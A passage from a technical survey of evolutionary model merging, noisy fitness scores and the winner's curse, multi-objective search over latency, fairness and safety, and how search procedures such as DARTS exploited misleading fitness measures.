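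The evaluation was less rigorous for the path searches. Akiba and colleagues tried every combination of source models and reported the best scores, so 36.4% and 55.2% are each the best of several results. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, changing which model came first raised the score from 12.8% to 23.2%. The developers of WizardMath and Abel also have not published their training data, which could have included some of the test questions in English. Both question sets come from the same benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of maths.

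### Cheaper fitness scores

Merging models takes little compute, but each merged model must then be run on a set of test questions to measure its fitness. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring 1,000 merges on 1,000 questions each would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card. Its method uses 20 to 100 questions per merge. A plain average over 20 questions would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large for most comparisons between merge recipes.

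To reduce the error, they use item response theory, which test designers developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A model with abilities γ answers question i correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · γ + βᵢ)),

where αᵢ describes the abilities that the question requires and βᵢ is its difficulty. Scoring works as follows:

1. The source models answer every question, which gives estimates of their abilities, γ₁ and γ₂.
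2. A merged model answers only the small sample.
3. The system assumes that the merged model's abilities are a₁γ₁ + a₂γ₂ and finds the values of a₁ and a₂ that best fit those answers.
4. It predicts the merged model's results on the remaining questions and combines them with the observed ones.

These estimates were more accurate than plain averages over the same small samples. But merging can produce models that do worse than either source model, so abilities do not always add up in this way. Mencattini and colleagues argue that the assumption has to hold only for successful merges.

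They compared their results on Japanese GSM8K with the merged model that Akiba and colleagues had released:

| Search | Merges scored | Questions per merge | Estimated time on one card | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 hours | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10.5 hours | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 hours | 34% |

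Mencattini and colleagues' own figures show a loss of seven to 15 points, although they conclude that the method does not sacrifice quality. The smaller fitness sample may not explain the whole loss, because their searches also scored fewer merges and used a partly different set of source models. Of the saving between the first two rows, a factor of about six comes from scoring fewer merges and a factor of about 12 from asking fewer questions.

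The test questions were not equally new to both methods. Mencattini and colleagues took their fitness questions from the GSM8K test set and tested on the rest. The earlier search had already used 1,069 of the set's 1,319 questions for selection, which may have slightly favoured its model. But the source models in MERGE³ seem to have answered the final test questions in step 1, so the fitness estimates contained some information about the test.

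They also merged an Italian model with itself to check whether their merges had only adapted to the format of the prompts. Its maths score fell, which they took as evidence that the ordinary merges had transferred skills. But merging a model with itself leaves very little to vary, so the result could hardly have adapted to the format. Merging the Italian model with an unrelated one would have been a stronger control.

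*Mergenetic* (2025) describes this project's software, which is available as a library. Users can pair different merging methods with different evolutionary algorithms and run the search on a single graphics card.

### Competition and choice of mates

CMA-ES produces one recipe for merging a fixed set of source models. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduces M2N2, which instead keeps a population of models and merges two at a time. It cuts both parents' lists of weights at the same random point, then mixes the parents in one ratio before the cut and the reverse ratio after it. The child joins the population if it outperforms the worst member. Because children can become parents, later models may combine their ancestors' weights in many separate segments.

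M2N2 also makes models compete for questions. If s(i, j) is 1 when model i answers question j correctly and 0 otherwise, the model's fitness is

Fᵢ = Σⱼ [s(i, j) / Σₖ s(k, j)].

In a population of 15, a question that every model can answer earns each model 1/15 of a point, while a question that only one model can answer earns that model a full point. Rare skills therefore survive even in models with mediocre overall scores. M2N2 chooses the first parent by this fitness and is more likely to choose a second parent that succeeds where the first fails, a preference that Abrantes and colleagues call attraction.

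They tested the method by merging a maths model with a model trained to act in simulated environments. Each search scored 1,000 merges, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Model or method | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (older version) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
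| M2N2 without the cut | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one number per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

M2N2 had the best average, but its maths score was little more than half of WizardMath's. Attraction made no clear difference, since its half-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did badly because it could mix the models only layer by layer. But M2N2 without the cut scored 61.2 with an even cruder method, mixing whole models in a single ratio. Perhaps CMA-ES did badly because 1,000 merges were too few to tune 32 numbers.

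The maths fitness questions came from the GSM8K training set, which Akiba and colleagues had found unreliable. The final test used different questions, so this does not directly affect its scores, but the search may have favoured merges that kept what WizardMath had memorised from its training data.

None of these merges used mutation, because random changes to the weights work badly in large models, so all the variation came from recombining the two sources. Abrantes and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that evolving models may also be selected for compatibility, since a model that drifts too far from the others can no longer produce good offspring.

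Other methods also keep a varied population. CycleQD, which Kuroki and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced in 2024, uses each task's score in turn as the fitness measure and keeps models that differ in their scores on the other tasks. In *EvoGM* (2026), a generative model learns which merging recipes tend to score well and proposes new ones. The best merged models become the source models for the next round.

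### Inheriting unwanted traits

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so a larger λ strengthens a source model's faults along with its skills. Selection can remove a fault only if the fault lowers the fitness score. Akiba and colleagues report that their merged models inherited limitations from their sources and sometimes gave incoherent answers. They did not train the merged models further to follow instructions or behave safely.

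In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. Including safety examples in the data that guided the merge reduced the problem.

Useful traits can also survive without selection. Abrantes and colleagues merged image generators and measured fitness only with Japanese captions, but the merged model could still interpret English ones. Images it generated from the same captions in the two languages had an average similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the Japanese source model and less than 0.6 for the English ones. Unmeasured abilities can also get worse, as logical inference did in the Japanese maths merge, so a good fitness score is weak evidence about traits that the fitness questions do not test.

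## Noisy fitness scores and the winner's curse

A fitness score can be inaccurate even for the ability it measures. An architecture trained twice gets two different accuracies, and a merged model's percentage of correct answers depends on which questions are in the test. The outer loop keeps the highest-scoring candidates, which tend to be lucky as well as good. The best of many noisy scores is therefore usually higher than the candidate's true ability, an effect known as the winner's curse.

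### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Write the score of candidate i as

yᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ,

where qᵢ is its true quality and eᵢ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each score is right on average, but the highest of N scores is not, because selection favours large positive errors. If all N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner is simply the candidate with the largest error. Its score exceeds its true quality by c × s on average, where c is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. A search ten times as long therefore adds only a little to the overstatement, while halving the noise halves it.

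Now suppose true quality also varies between candidates, with standard deviation τ. The winner then owes part of its lead to quality and part to luck, and the expected overstatement is

c × s² / √(τ² + s²).

Luck accounts for s²/(τ² + s²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate. The table uses 1,000 candidates and s = 1.5 points. The last column compares the winner with the truly best candidate.

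| Spread of true quality, τ | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement | Quality lost through noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the reported score is badly wrong, but the choice does no harm because every candidate is equally good. An evolving population moves toward this row as it fills with similar descendants of good parents. The differences in quality shrink while the noise stays the same, so selection depends more and more on luck late in a search.

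The accuracies of the random architectures from the DARTS space had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the small changes on retraining imply that s is about 0.12. As a rough estimate, luck in training would then account for about a quarter of the best architecture's lead.

### The merging search as an example

In their Japanese maths experiment, Akiba and colleagues scored 1,000 trials on the same 1,069 questions and kept the best. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,069), or 1.5 points. If all 1,000 merges were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be about five points too high.

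The real bias was probably smaller. An unusually easy set of questions raises every merge's score, so it has little effect on which one wins. Similar recipes also produce models that get mostly the same questions right. If the errors in every pair of scores have correlation ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 2.5 points. Many early trials were probably also too weak to compete with later ones.

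The models always chose the most probable next word, so a merged model would give the same answers if tested on the same questions again. The noise comes from the choice of questions, and only more or different questions would reduce it.

The winner's 52.0% comes from 250 other questions, so the search did not bias it. But this score has a standard error of 3.2 points, as large as the gap between 52.0% for the evolved weights and 55.2% after the additional path search. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison depends only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. The second model got eight more right. If there were 20 such questions, the second model was right on 14 and the first on 6, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if there were 12 or fewer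 such questions.

The 55.2% was the highest score among several combinations tested on those 250 questions, so the winner's curse affects it too. With just three equally good models and independent errors, the highest score would be 2.7 points too high on average.

### Measurements of the effect

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned the hyperparameters of a simple classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, tests a model on each part after training it on the others, and averages the results. They could also calculate the true error, because they had designed the data source. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

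They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, one with a single scale setting for all input features and one with a separate setting for each feature. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. But it had a higher test error on most of the datasets, because the extra settings mostly gave the search more ways to fit the peculiarities of the sample. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the selection score improved from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better), while test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

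Such errors can also distort comparisons between methods. Some researchers tune hyperparameters once on all their data and then split it for testing. Cawley and Talbot found that this understated error rates by 0.02 to 1.19 points, often as much as the difference between competing algorithms. Another flawed procedure made one of three equally good classifiers appear significantly better than the others. In architecture search, *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* reports cases where reproducing a published result took several runs of the same code, which suggests the original result was lucky.

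In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish overtuning from the gap between the leader's validation error and its true error, which includes the winner's curse. Overtuning is how much higher the current leader's true error is than that of the best earlier leader. The gap does no harm if the search still picks a good candidate, but overtuning means the search discarded a better one.

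One reanalysis covered seven public collections of tuning runs, which used random search or fixed grids. Among runs where tuning brought at least a small improvement, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning left a setting worse than the one the search had started with. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning gained almost nothing. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had severe overtuning in more than 15% of runs.

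Overtuning was more common with small datasets, flexible models and a single held-out validation set. It also became more common in longer searches, though the increase levelled off. Random search does not generate new candidates from its top scorers, so these results measure only the performance lost by choosing the wrong candidate. In an evolutionary search, a candidate that scores well by luck also produces offspring, which use up evaluations that could have gone to the offspring of better parents.

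### Noise in architecture search and PBT

In *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022) searched for networks that outline organs in medical scans. Among the best 20% of networks in one search, scores from two random seeds had a rank correlation below 0.1, so one seed's ranking barely predicted the other's. In Ying and colleagues' NAS-Bench-101 table, the best network under one seed was also not the best under another.

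They then compared three ways of scoring a candidate: a single training run, five-fold cross-validation (five runs), and five-fold cross-validation repeated with three different splits (15 runs). Every search had the same total number of training runs, so more careful scoring meant fewer candidates. The table shows results on prostate scans for an evolutionary algorithm that also used a model to predict fitness. Scores measure overlap with an expert's outline, from 0 to 1, and quality is measured by retraining the best networks with new seeds and splits.

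| Runs per candidate | Candidates, large budget | Fitness, large budget | Quality, large budget | Quality, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 600 | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.711 |
| 15 | 200 | 0.713 | 0.717 | 0.689 |

Single-run fitness was 0.058 too high, although a validation set that happened to be easy may explain part of that gap. The networks selected using single-run fitness were still only slightly worse. Five runs per candidate gave a small but statistically significant improvement at the large budget, on both prostate and heart scans. At the small budget, 15 runs per candidate left only 25 candidates, and quality fell.

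Noise can also change which search method looks best. NAS-Bench-101 contains three training runs for each cell, and researchers commonly simulate a real search by giving the algorithm the result of only one. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) does this and then judges the winner by its average test accuracy over all three. When *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) removed much of the noise, simple local search, which moves to better neighbouring architectures until it finds none, beat every other algorithm tested. With the usual noise, it only matched Bayesian optimization.

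There seem to be no controlled studies of population-based training (PBT) that vary only the noise. A lucky score doesn't last long in PBT, because workers keep training and soon get new scores, but a mistaken copy permanently erases the weights it overwrites. If two of eight equally good workers copy from the top two in each round, chance alone would leave all eight with the same ancestor after about 20 rounds on average. Larger populations lose variety more slowly. Dalibard and Jaderberg used sub-populations of eight for image classification, where training was stable, and 18 for reinforcement learning, where it was more random.

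### What the remedies cost

Averaging k independent scores reduces the noise from s to s/√k, but a fixed budget then covers only 1/k as many candidates. The table shows the winner's true lead over the average candidate, in multiples of τ, for random search with 1,000 training runs.

| Runs per candidate | Candidates | Noise a third of τ | Noise equal to τ | Noise three times τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
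| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 67 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Repeated scoring helps distinguish candidates that are nearly equal, but it is wasteful when they differ greatly. It therefore makes sense to score early candidates once and rescore only the finalists.

Significance tests, such as the t-test in some versions of PBT, can use scores that the search has already produced, but they slow selection. A test at the 5% level needs about 16 scores per candidate to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the noise in one score. FIRE PBT compares two training curves point by point and requires a p-value below 0.01, which means a network has to be ahead at 11 or more of 12 points. But neighbouring points on a curve are not independent, so the true error rate is probably higher than 1%.

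Testing the finalists on fresh data gives each one a score independent of the search. Akiba and colleagues did this in the path search, holding back 200 of the 1,069 questions to choose among models from different stages of the search. This leaves fewer questions for the search, and a score based on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. Choosing the best of many such scores reintroduces the bias, so an unbiased final figure still requires a separate test set. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which setting aside an extra selection set made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for tuning.

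Another option, which takes less compute, is to draw a new random split of the same data for each candidate, so that no candidate can benefit from one lucky split for the whole search. Schneider and colleagues found that this reduced overtuning when tuning relied on a single held-out set and one accuracy measure, but slightly increased it across all their conditions combined.

Shrinkage corrects the scores without further evaluations. It pulls each score towards the average μ:

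estimated quality = μ + (yᵢ − μ) × τ²/(τ² + s²).

This gives a more accurate estimate, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the average merge gets 50% and τ is 3 points. A merge that scores 56% on 100 questions has an estimated quality of 51.6%, while one that scores 55% on 1,000 questions has 53.9%. The method needs estimates of τ and s, which researchers can get by scoring some candidates twice. Bayesian optimization can do something similar by choosing the setting its statistical model predicts is best, rather than the one with the best observed score.

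Shorter lifetimes, as in aging evolution, limit how long a lucky candidate can reproduce. But the search also discards truly good candidates and must train their descendants to preserve their strengths. Aging does not correct the final choice either, because the algorithm that Real and colleagues describe returns the most accurate model in its whole history, including models removed from the population. With 20,000 equally good models, the highest score would be about four standard deviations too high. Retraining the top 20 models guarded against this and took only about 2% as many training passes as the search, although each pass took more compute because the networks were larger.

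### Noise and a wrong measure

These remedies assume that averaging scores over many evaluations would rank candidates correctly, so they do not help when the outer loop measures the wrong thing. More validation images would not have stopped PBT from cutting the learning rate too early on ImageNet, because they would only have made the estimate of current accuracy more precise. Similarly, repeated evaluation does not correct the score of a merged model that recalls maths problems from its training data.

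A gap between validation and test scores does not by itself show which kind of error is present. In Dalibard and Jaderberg's ImageNet experiment, PBT's best networks scored 4.9 points higher on the validation images than on the test images. Random search had a similar gap of about 4.5 points. With 10,000 validation images, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and even the best of 10,000 independent scores would be less than two points too high. Most of the gap probably arose because the validation images came from ImageNet's training set and the test images did not.

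Scoring the winners again on the same measure, with new seeds or new examples, helps distinguish lucky scores from real gains on a misleading proxy task. In the search that produced the Lion optimizer, fitness on small models kept rising after performance on a larger task had started to fall. Retraining small models with new seeds, using the optimizers that won late in the search, would show how much of that rise was luck. Any remaining improvement would be real, but only on a proxy task that had stopped predicting performance on large models.

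## Constraints and secondary objectives in the fitness function

A network for a phone has to be fast as well as accurate, but selection on accuracy alone affects speed only by chance or as a side effect, as it did for AmoebaNet. An outer loop can account for a second property in three main ways. A hard limit rejects every candidate that exceeds it. A weighted score combines the measurements into one number. Pareto ranking keeps the measurements separate and prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both.

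### Five candidates, ranked

The table shows five invented image classifiers. Latency is the time a network takes to process one picture.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Latency | Front | Crowding distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40 ms | 1 | Infinite | Joint 1st |
| B | 74% | 60 ms | 1 | 1.00 | 4th |
| C | 75% | 70 ms | 1 | 1.25 | 3rd |
| D | 78% | 120 ms | 1 | Infinite | Joint 1st |
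| E | 73% | 80 ms | 2 | Infinite | 5th |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B and C both dominate E, because they are faster and more accurate. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002, ranks candidates as follows:

1. Put every candidate that no other dominates into front 1.
2. Set those aside, put the undominated candidates among the rest into front 2, and repeat until none are left.
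3. Within each front, rank candidates by crowding distance, which favours those with no close neighbours. The candidates at the ends get an infinite distance. For each of the others, take the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divide it by the front's full range on that objective, and add the results.

C lies between B and D, so its crowding distance is (78 − 74)/8 + (120 − 60)/80 = 1.25. B's is 1.00, so C ranks higher.

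This ranking gives the search a varied set of parents, but a person still has to make the final choice. A hard limit of 80 ms selects C, but it treats a network that takes 81 ms the same as one that takes 500 ms, so it can't guide the search until some candidates are within the limit.

Pareto ranking becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. With K unrelated objectives, a random candidate dominates another with probability 1/2ᴷ, which is 1 in 4 for two objectives and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. With ten objectives, nearly every member of a small population would be in the first front.

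### The MnasNet score

*MnasNet* (2018), from Google, describes a search for image classifiers that run well on phones. The search used reinforcement learning, though the researchers expected evolution to work too. Its weighted score was

accuracy × (latency / target)ʷ, with w = −0.07.

Doubling latency multiplies the score by 2^−0.07, or about 0.95, so the score rises only if accuracy improves by more than about 5% in relative terms, for example from 70% to just over 73.5%. The researchers chose this exponent because they had found that doubling latency usually raised accuracy by about 5%. An exponent of −0.03 would require a gain of only 2.1%, and −0.09 would require 6.4%.

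Small changes in the exponent w can change which candidate wins. With a target of 80 ms and w = −0.07, candidate D scores 75.8 and beats C at 75.7, although D takes 120 ms. C wins at w = −0.08, B at −0.09 and A at −0.14.

The target has no effect on the ranking, because the score equals accuracy × latencyʷ × target⁻ʷ and the last factor is the same for every candidate. The same formula applies on both sides of the target, so the search can easily drift past it. With a target of 75 ms, the MnasNet search sampled networks from under 40 ms to over 110 ms. They were concentrated near 75 ms, perhaps because the search space consisted of variations on MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network that takes 75 ms.

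The researchers picked three networks from this search, with latencies of 78, 84 and 103 ms and final accuracies of 75.2%, 75.6% and 76.7%. The formula gives all three a score of 75.0 at these accuracies. This spread suited the researchers, who wanted several trade-offs from one search, but it would not suit someone with a strict latency limit.

Another version of the penalty was closer to a hard limit, with an exponent of 0 below the target and −1 above it. A network 10% over the target then lost 9% of its score, and the search concentrated on faster networks, which avoided the penalty.

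### Aiming at the target

In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted the most accurate network at a fixed latency. When they used the MnasNet score, they typically had to run seven searches, with exponents from −0.03 to −0.09, to find a network close to the target latency. They had to tune the exponent again when they changed the search space.

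The harder penalty made the search undershoot the latency target instead. The TuNAS system also uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a probability distribution over networks. A severe penalty pushes the whole distribution below the limit so that few samples exceed it. With a target of about 85 ms, the search sampled networks that took about 75 ms.

TuNAS therefore uses a different score:

Q + β|T/T₀ − 1|,

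where Q is accuracy, T is latency, T₀ is the target and β is negative. This penalizes networks for being either too slow or too fast. With a target of 84 ms, five searches found networks that took 84.1 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The MnasNet score gave 79.5 ms with a standard deviation of 3.3. Validation accuracy was almost the same, at 76.4% and 76.2%, so the main benefit was needing one search instead of seven.

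Penalizing fast networks makes sense only if slower ones are usually more accurate. In the invented example, with accuracy as a fraction, β = −0.1 selects C and β = −0.2 selects E. E is slower and less accurate than C, but it is exactly on target. Such a choice is less likely in a large search space, which probably contains good networks close to any reasonable target.

Bender and colleagues also restricted random search to networks within 1 ms of the target. In the smallest of three search spaces, the best of 50 random networks averaged 74.0% test accuracy, compared with 75.0% for TuNAS. In a larger space, the figures were 73.2% and 75.3%. Random search also used two to three times as much computation, so the advantage of TuNAS came from its search method as well as the search space.

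### Counting operations or timing the device

Many searches estimate cost by counting arithmetic operations, which requires no access to the device. *NSGA-Net* (2018), for example, minimizes both error and operation count. But a low count does not guarantee a fast network, as these measurements from *MnasNet* show:

| Network | Operations per picture | Latency on a Pixel 1 phone | ImageNet accuracy |
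|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 575 million | 113 ms | 70.6% |
| NASNet-A | 564 million | 183 ms | 74.0% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 555 million | 190 ms | 74.5% |
| MnasNet-A1 | 312 million | 78 ms | 75.2% |

Among the first three, AmoebaNet-A has the fewest operations but the longest latency. Selecting on operation count would reward any change that lowered the count, even if it made the network slower.

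MnasNet timed every candidate on a phone and included latency in the score. With NASNet's search space, this cut latency from 183 to 100 ms but lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.0%. Switching to a new search space improved both, to 78 ms and 75.2%, so the better trade-off came largely from the new space.

Latency figures also depend on the setup. The original paper reports 77 ms for MnasNet-B1, while the simulated latency used for TuNAS is 84.5 ms. For MobileNetV2, the two figures are 75 and 77.2 ms.

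### Population-based training with several objectives

In *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023) replaced PBT's single fitness score with Pareto ranking. Within each Pareto front, they next ranked the network whose scores were furthest from those already ranked, which worked slightly better than using crowding distance. In each population of 32 networks, the bottom quarter copied from the top quarter after every two passes through the data.

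Some experiments traded accuracy against fairness, and others against robustness to adversarial pictures, which contain small changes meant to fool a classifier. In both cases, the second objective was also part of the inner loop's loss. For fairness, the loss was

prediction error + λ × difference between groups,

and the outer loop mutated λ. Gradient descent therefore pursued both objectives, and selection kept networks with different balances between them.

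The researchers compared fronts by hypervolume, the area between a front and a fixed point worse than every candidate on the front. A dominated candidate adds nothing to this area. On every task, multi-objective PBT had a larger average hypervolume than random search, ordinary PBT and MO-ASHA, which stops weak candidates early.

These results come from the same validation data that guided selection. A Pareto front is also subject to the winner's curse, since a lucky score on one objective can keep a candidate on it. Dushatskiy and colleagues therefore rescored each front on test data and removed members that were now dominated, and multi-objective PBT still led. On a particle physics dataset, where the objectives were precision and recall, its lead over MO-ASHA was about 1.8 points on both validation and test data. On a fairness task with income data, the test scores were much closer, at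 3.79 for multi-objective PBT and 3.75 for MO-ASHA.

Leaving robustness out of the fitness measure reduced test hypervolume. On CIFAR-10, PBT with accuracy as its only objective reached 24.5, compared with 35.0 for the multi-objective version. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 12.0 and 19.0.

Measuring fairness caused a different problem. One task was to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face attractive, and the fairness measure was the difference between the average predictions for men and women. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a difference of zero, which is a perfect score. Many such classifiers appeared in the population, because Pareto ranking keeps a candidate with a perfect score on one objective however badly it does on the others.

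Dushatskiy and colleagues tried a hard constraint that ranked a classifier below all the others if it was no more accurate than one that always gives the same answer. This reduced the number of trivial classifiers but barely improved the hypervolume, so they did not use it in the main experiments.

### Fairness in face recognition

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, first measured how choosing networks by accuracy affects fairness. They trained 29 existing architectures in 355 runs on two face datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. For each picture, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. Their main fairness measure, rank disparity, was the difference between the average counts for men and women. Among reasonably accurate networks, the correlation between rank disparity and error was only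 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so low error was a poor guide to fairness.

They then used Bayesian optimization to search over 729 architectures, along with the learning rate, optimizer and loss, based on both error and rank disparity. In one comparison, the network it found was more accurate than one from NSGA-II (96.3% against 86.8%) and had a lower rank disparity.

The gains mostly held on new data. On the CelebA validation set, the three searched networks dominated every existing network with reasonable accuracy. On the test set, one existing network joined the Pareto front, but its error was 13%, compared with 3% to 4% for the searched networks. The VGGFace2 network also kept its advantage on faces from other collections. On one of these, AgeDB, it identified 80.0% of faces correctly, compared with 71.9% for the best existing network in the comparison. Its largest accuracy gap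 between age groups was 18.8 points, compared with 21.1 for the fairest existing network, although the search had used only gender. On a dataset with race labels, the searched networks were on the Pareto front for all five fairness measures.

However, the result depends on how one measures fairness. On VGGFace2, the searched network had an error of 3.66% and an accuracy gap of 3.0 points between men and women. With equal numbers of each, this means error rates of about 2.2% for men and 5.2% for women, more than twice as high. Selection had reduced the absolute gap, partly by reducing errors overall. The network from NSGA-II made many more errors, but the relative difference between men and women was smaller.

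Dooley and colleagues also warn that their results may not generalize beyond the few datasets and measures they studied, and that reducing a system's bias does not settle whether anyone should use it.

### Speed, memory and safety in language models

*STAR* (2024) evolves small language model architectures for low perplexity and a small cache, the memory a model uses to keep track of earlier text. Evolution cut cache size by 40% relative to the initial population and also improved perplexity. At 4,096 tokens, the evolved design needed 90% less cache than a standard Transformer and 36% less than a hybrid design. It matched the hybrid's perplexity and beat both on four language tests.

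*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) uses aging evolution. Each cycle modifies ten architectures, for example by replacing an operation or changing the number of blocks, and trains them on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity after this short training measures quality, and a table of earlier timings gives a quick estimate of latency. However, selection can favor architectures whose latency the table underestimates.

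The search in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) discards architectures that are too slow or need too much memory on the target device, then ranks the rest by how much they add to the hypervolume of the Pareto front for quality, latency and memory. The final design uses short convolutions in most layers and attention in only a few.

Merging can produce a similar range of models. Mencattini and colleagues use NSGA-II for merges with several objectives. In held-out comparisons on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) had a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 settings.

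Safety can also be an objective. *Merge and Guide* (2025) notes that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and argues for finding a Pareto front instead of a single model. But a model that refuses every request could get a perfect harmlessness score, much like the classifiers that gave everyone the same answer, so a search on these two objectives would also need to set a minimum for helpfulness.

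A model can also meet a hard limit on harmful answers by luck. Of 1,000 models that each give a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, about 134 would pass a test of 200 independent prompts that allows no failures (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134).

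## How evolved candidates exploited their fitness measures

The classifiers that got a perfect fairness score by giving everyone the same answer would have got the same score on new pictures, so luck does not explain the result. Giving everyone the same answer counts as fair under that measure. An outer loop keeps whatever scores well, and researchers have often found that candidates got high scores in ways they did not want.

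A fitness measure can fail in three places:

- The proxy task may reward the wrong thing. The score is accurate, but a good result on the proxy does not lead to a good result on the real task.
- The scorer may give high marks to bad work.
- A candidate may be able to alter the scoring, by changing the records the scorer reads or by avoiding one of its checks.

In several cases from earlier sections, the proxy task was a poor measure of the real goal. Population-based training cut learning rates too early because it measured accuracy too soon. Some programs in AutoML-Zero used learning rates that suited only the search tasks, and merged models could score well by recalling maths problems instead of solving them.

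### Networks full of skip connections

DARTS provides the best-measured example of a misleading proxy. Since it searches by gradient descent, this kind of failure is not peculiar to evolution.

At each connection in a cell, DARTS runs all the candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs. Operation o has an adjustable number αₒ, and its share of the mixture is

exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₖ),

where the sum covers all the operations on offer. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's weights to reduce the training loss and adjusting the α values to reduce the validation loss. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest shares, discards the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search therefore scores a mixture, but its product is a network in which most of the mixture is missing.

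One of the operations is the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged and has no weights to train. *DARTS+* (2019) reports that long searches tend to select too many skip connections and produce poor networks, a failure it calls the collapse of DARTS. In five runs reported in *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022), test error correlated strongly with the percentage of skip connections.

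*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) studied the collapse in four small search spaces. One offered only a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight operations in a CIFAR-10 cell. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10. For each method, the researchers ran four searches and used a validation run to choose among the results.

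| Operations on offer | DARTS | DARTS, stopped early | Random search with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per connection, chosen in advance | 3.84% | 3.01% | 3.23% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.66% |
| Convolution, skip or all zeros | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.95% |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20% | 3.71% | 8.07% |

The validation error of the mixture, the measure DARTS used, fell and levelled off, while the networks taken from the mixture got worse. In another search space, Zela and colleagues had already evaluated all 81 possible architectures. DARTS came close to the best of them, but its choices got worse after about 40 passes through the data.

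A better search score could even accompany a worse final result. In a task of matching points between two camera images, Zela and colleagues varied how strongly the search distorted its training images. The setting with the lowest search error, 3.28, led to a test error of 3.37. The strongest distortion gave the highest search error, 7.45, but the lowest test error, 2.33.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *DARTS-* that skip connections have an advantage over other operations and can become dominant even from a small share. They conjectured that this advantage causes the collapse. The advantage probably arises because a skip connection running beside a convolution makes the whole mixture easier to train. Its share then reflects how much it helps other operations, which the final selection may discard. Chu and colleagues added a separate skip connection that did not compete for a share,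 so that the mixture had this help regardless of the shares.

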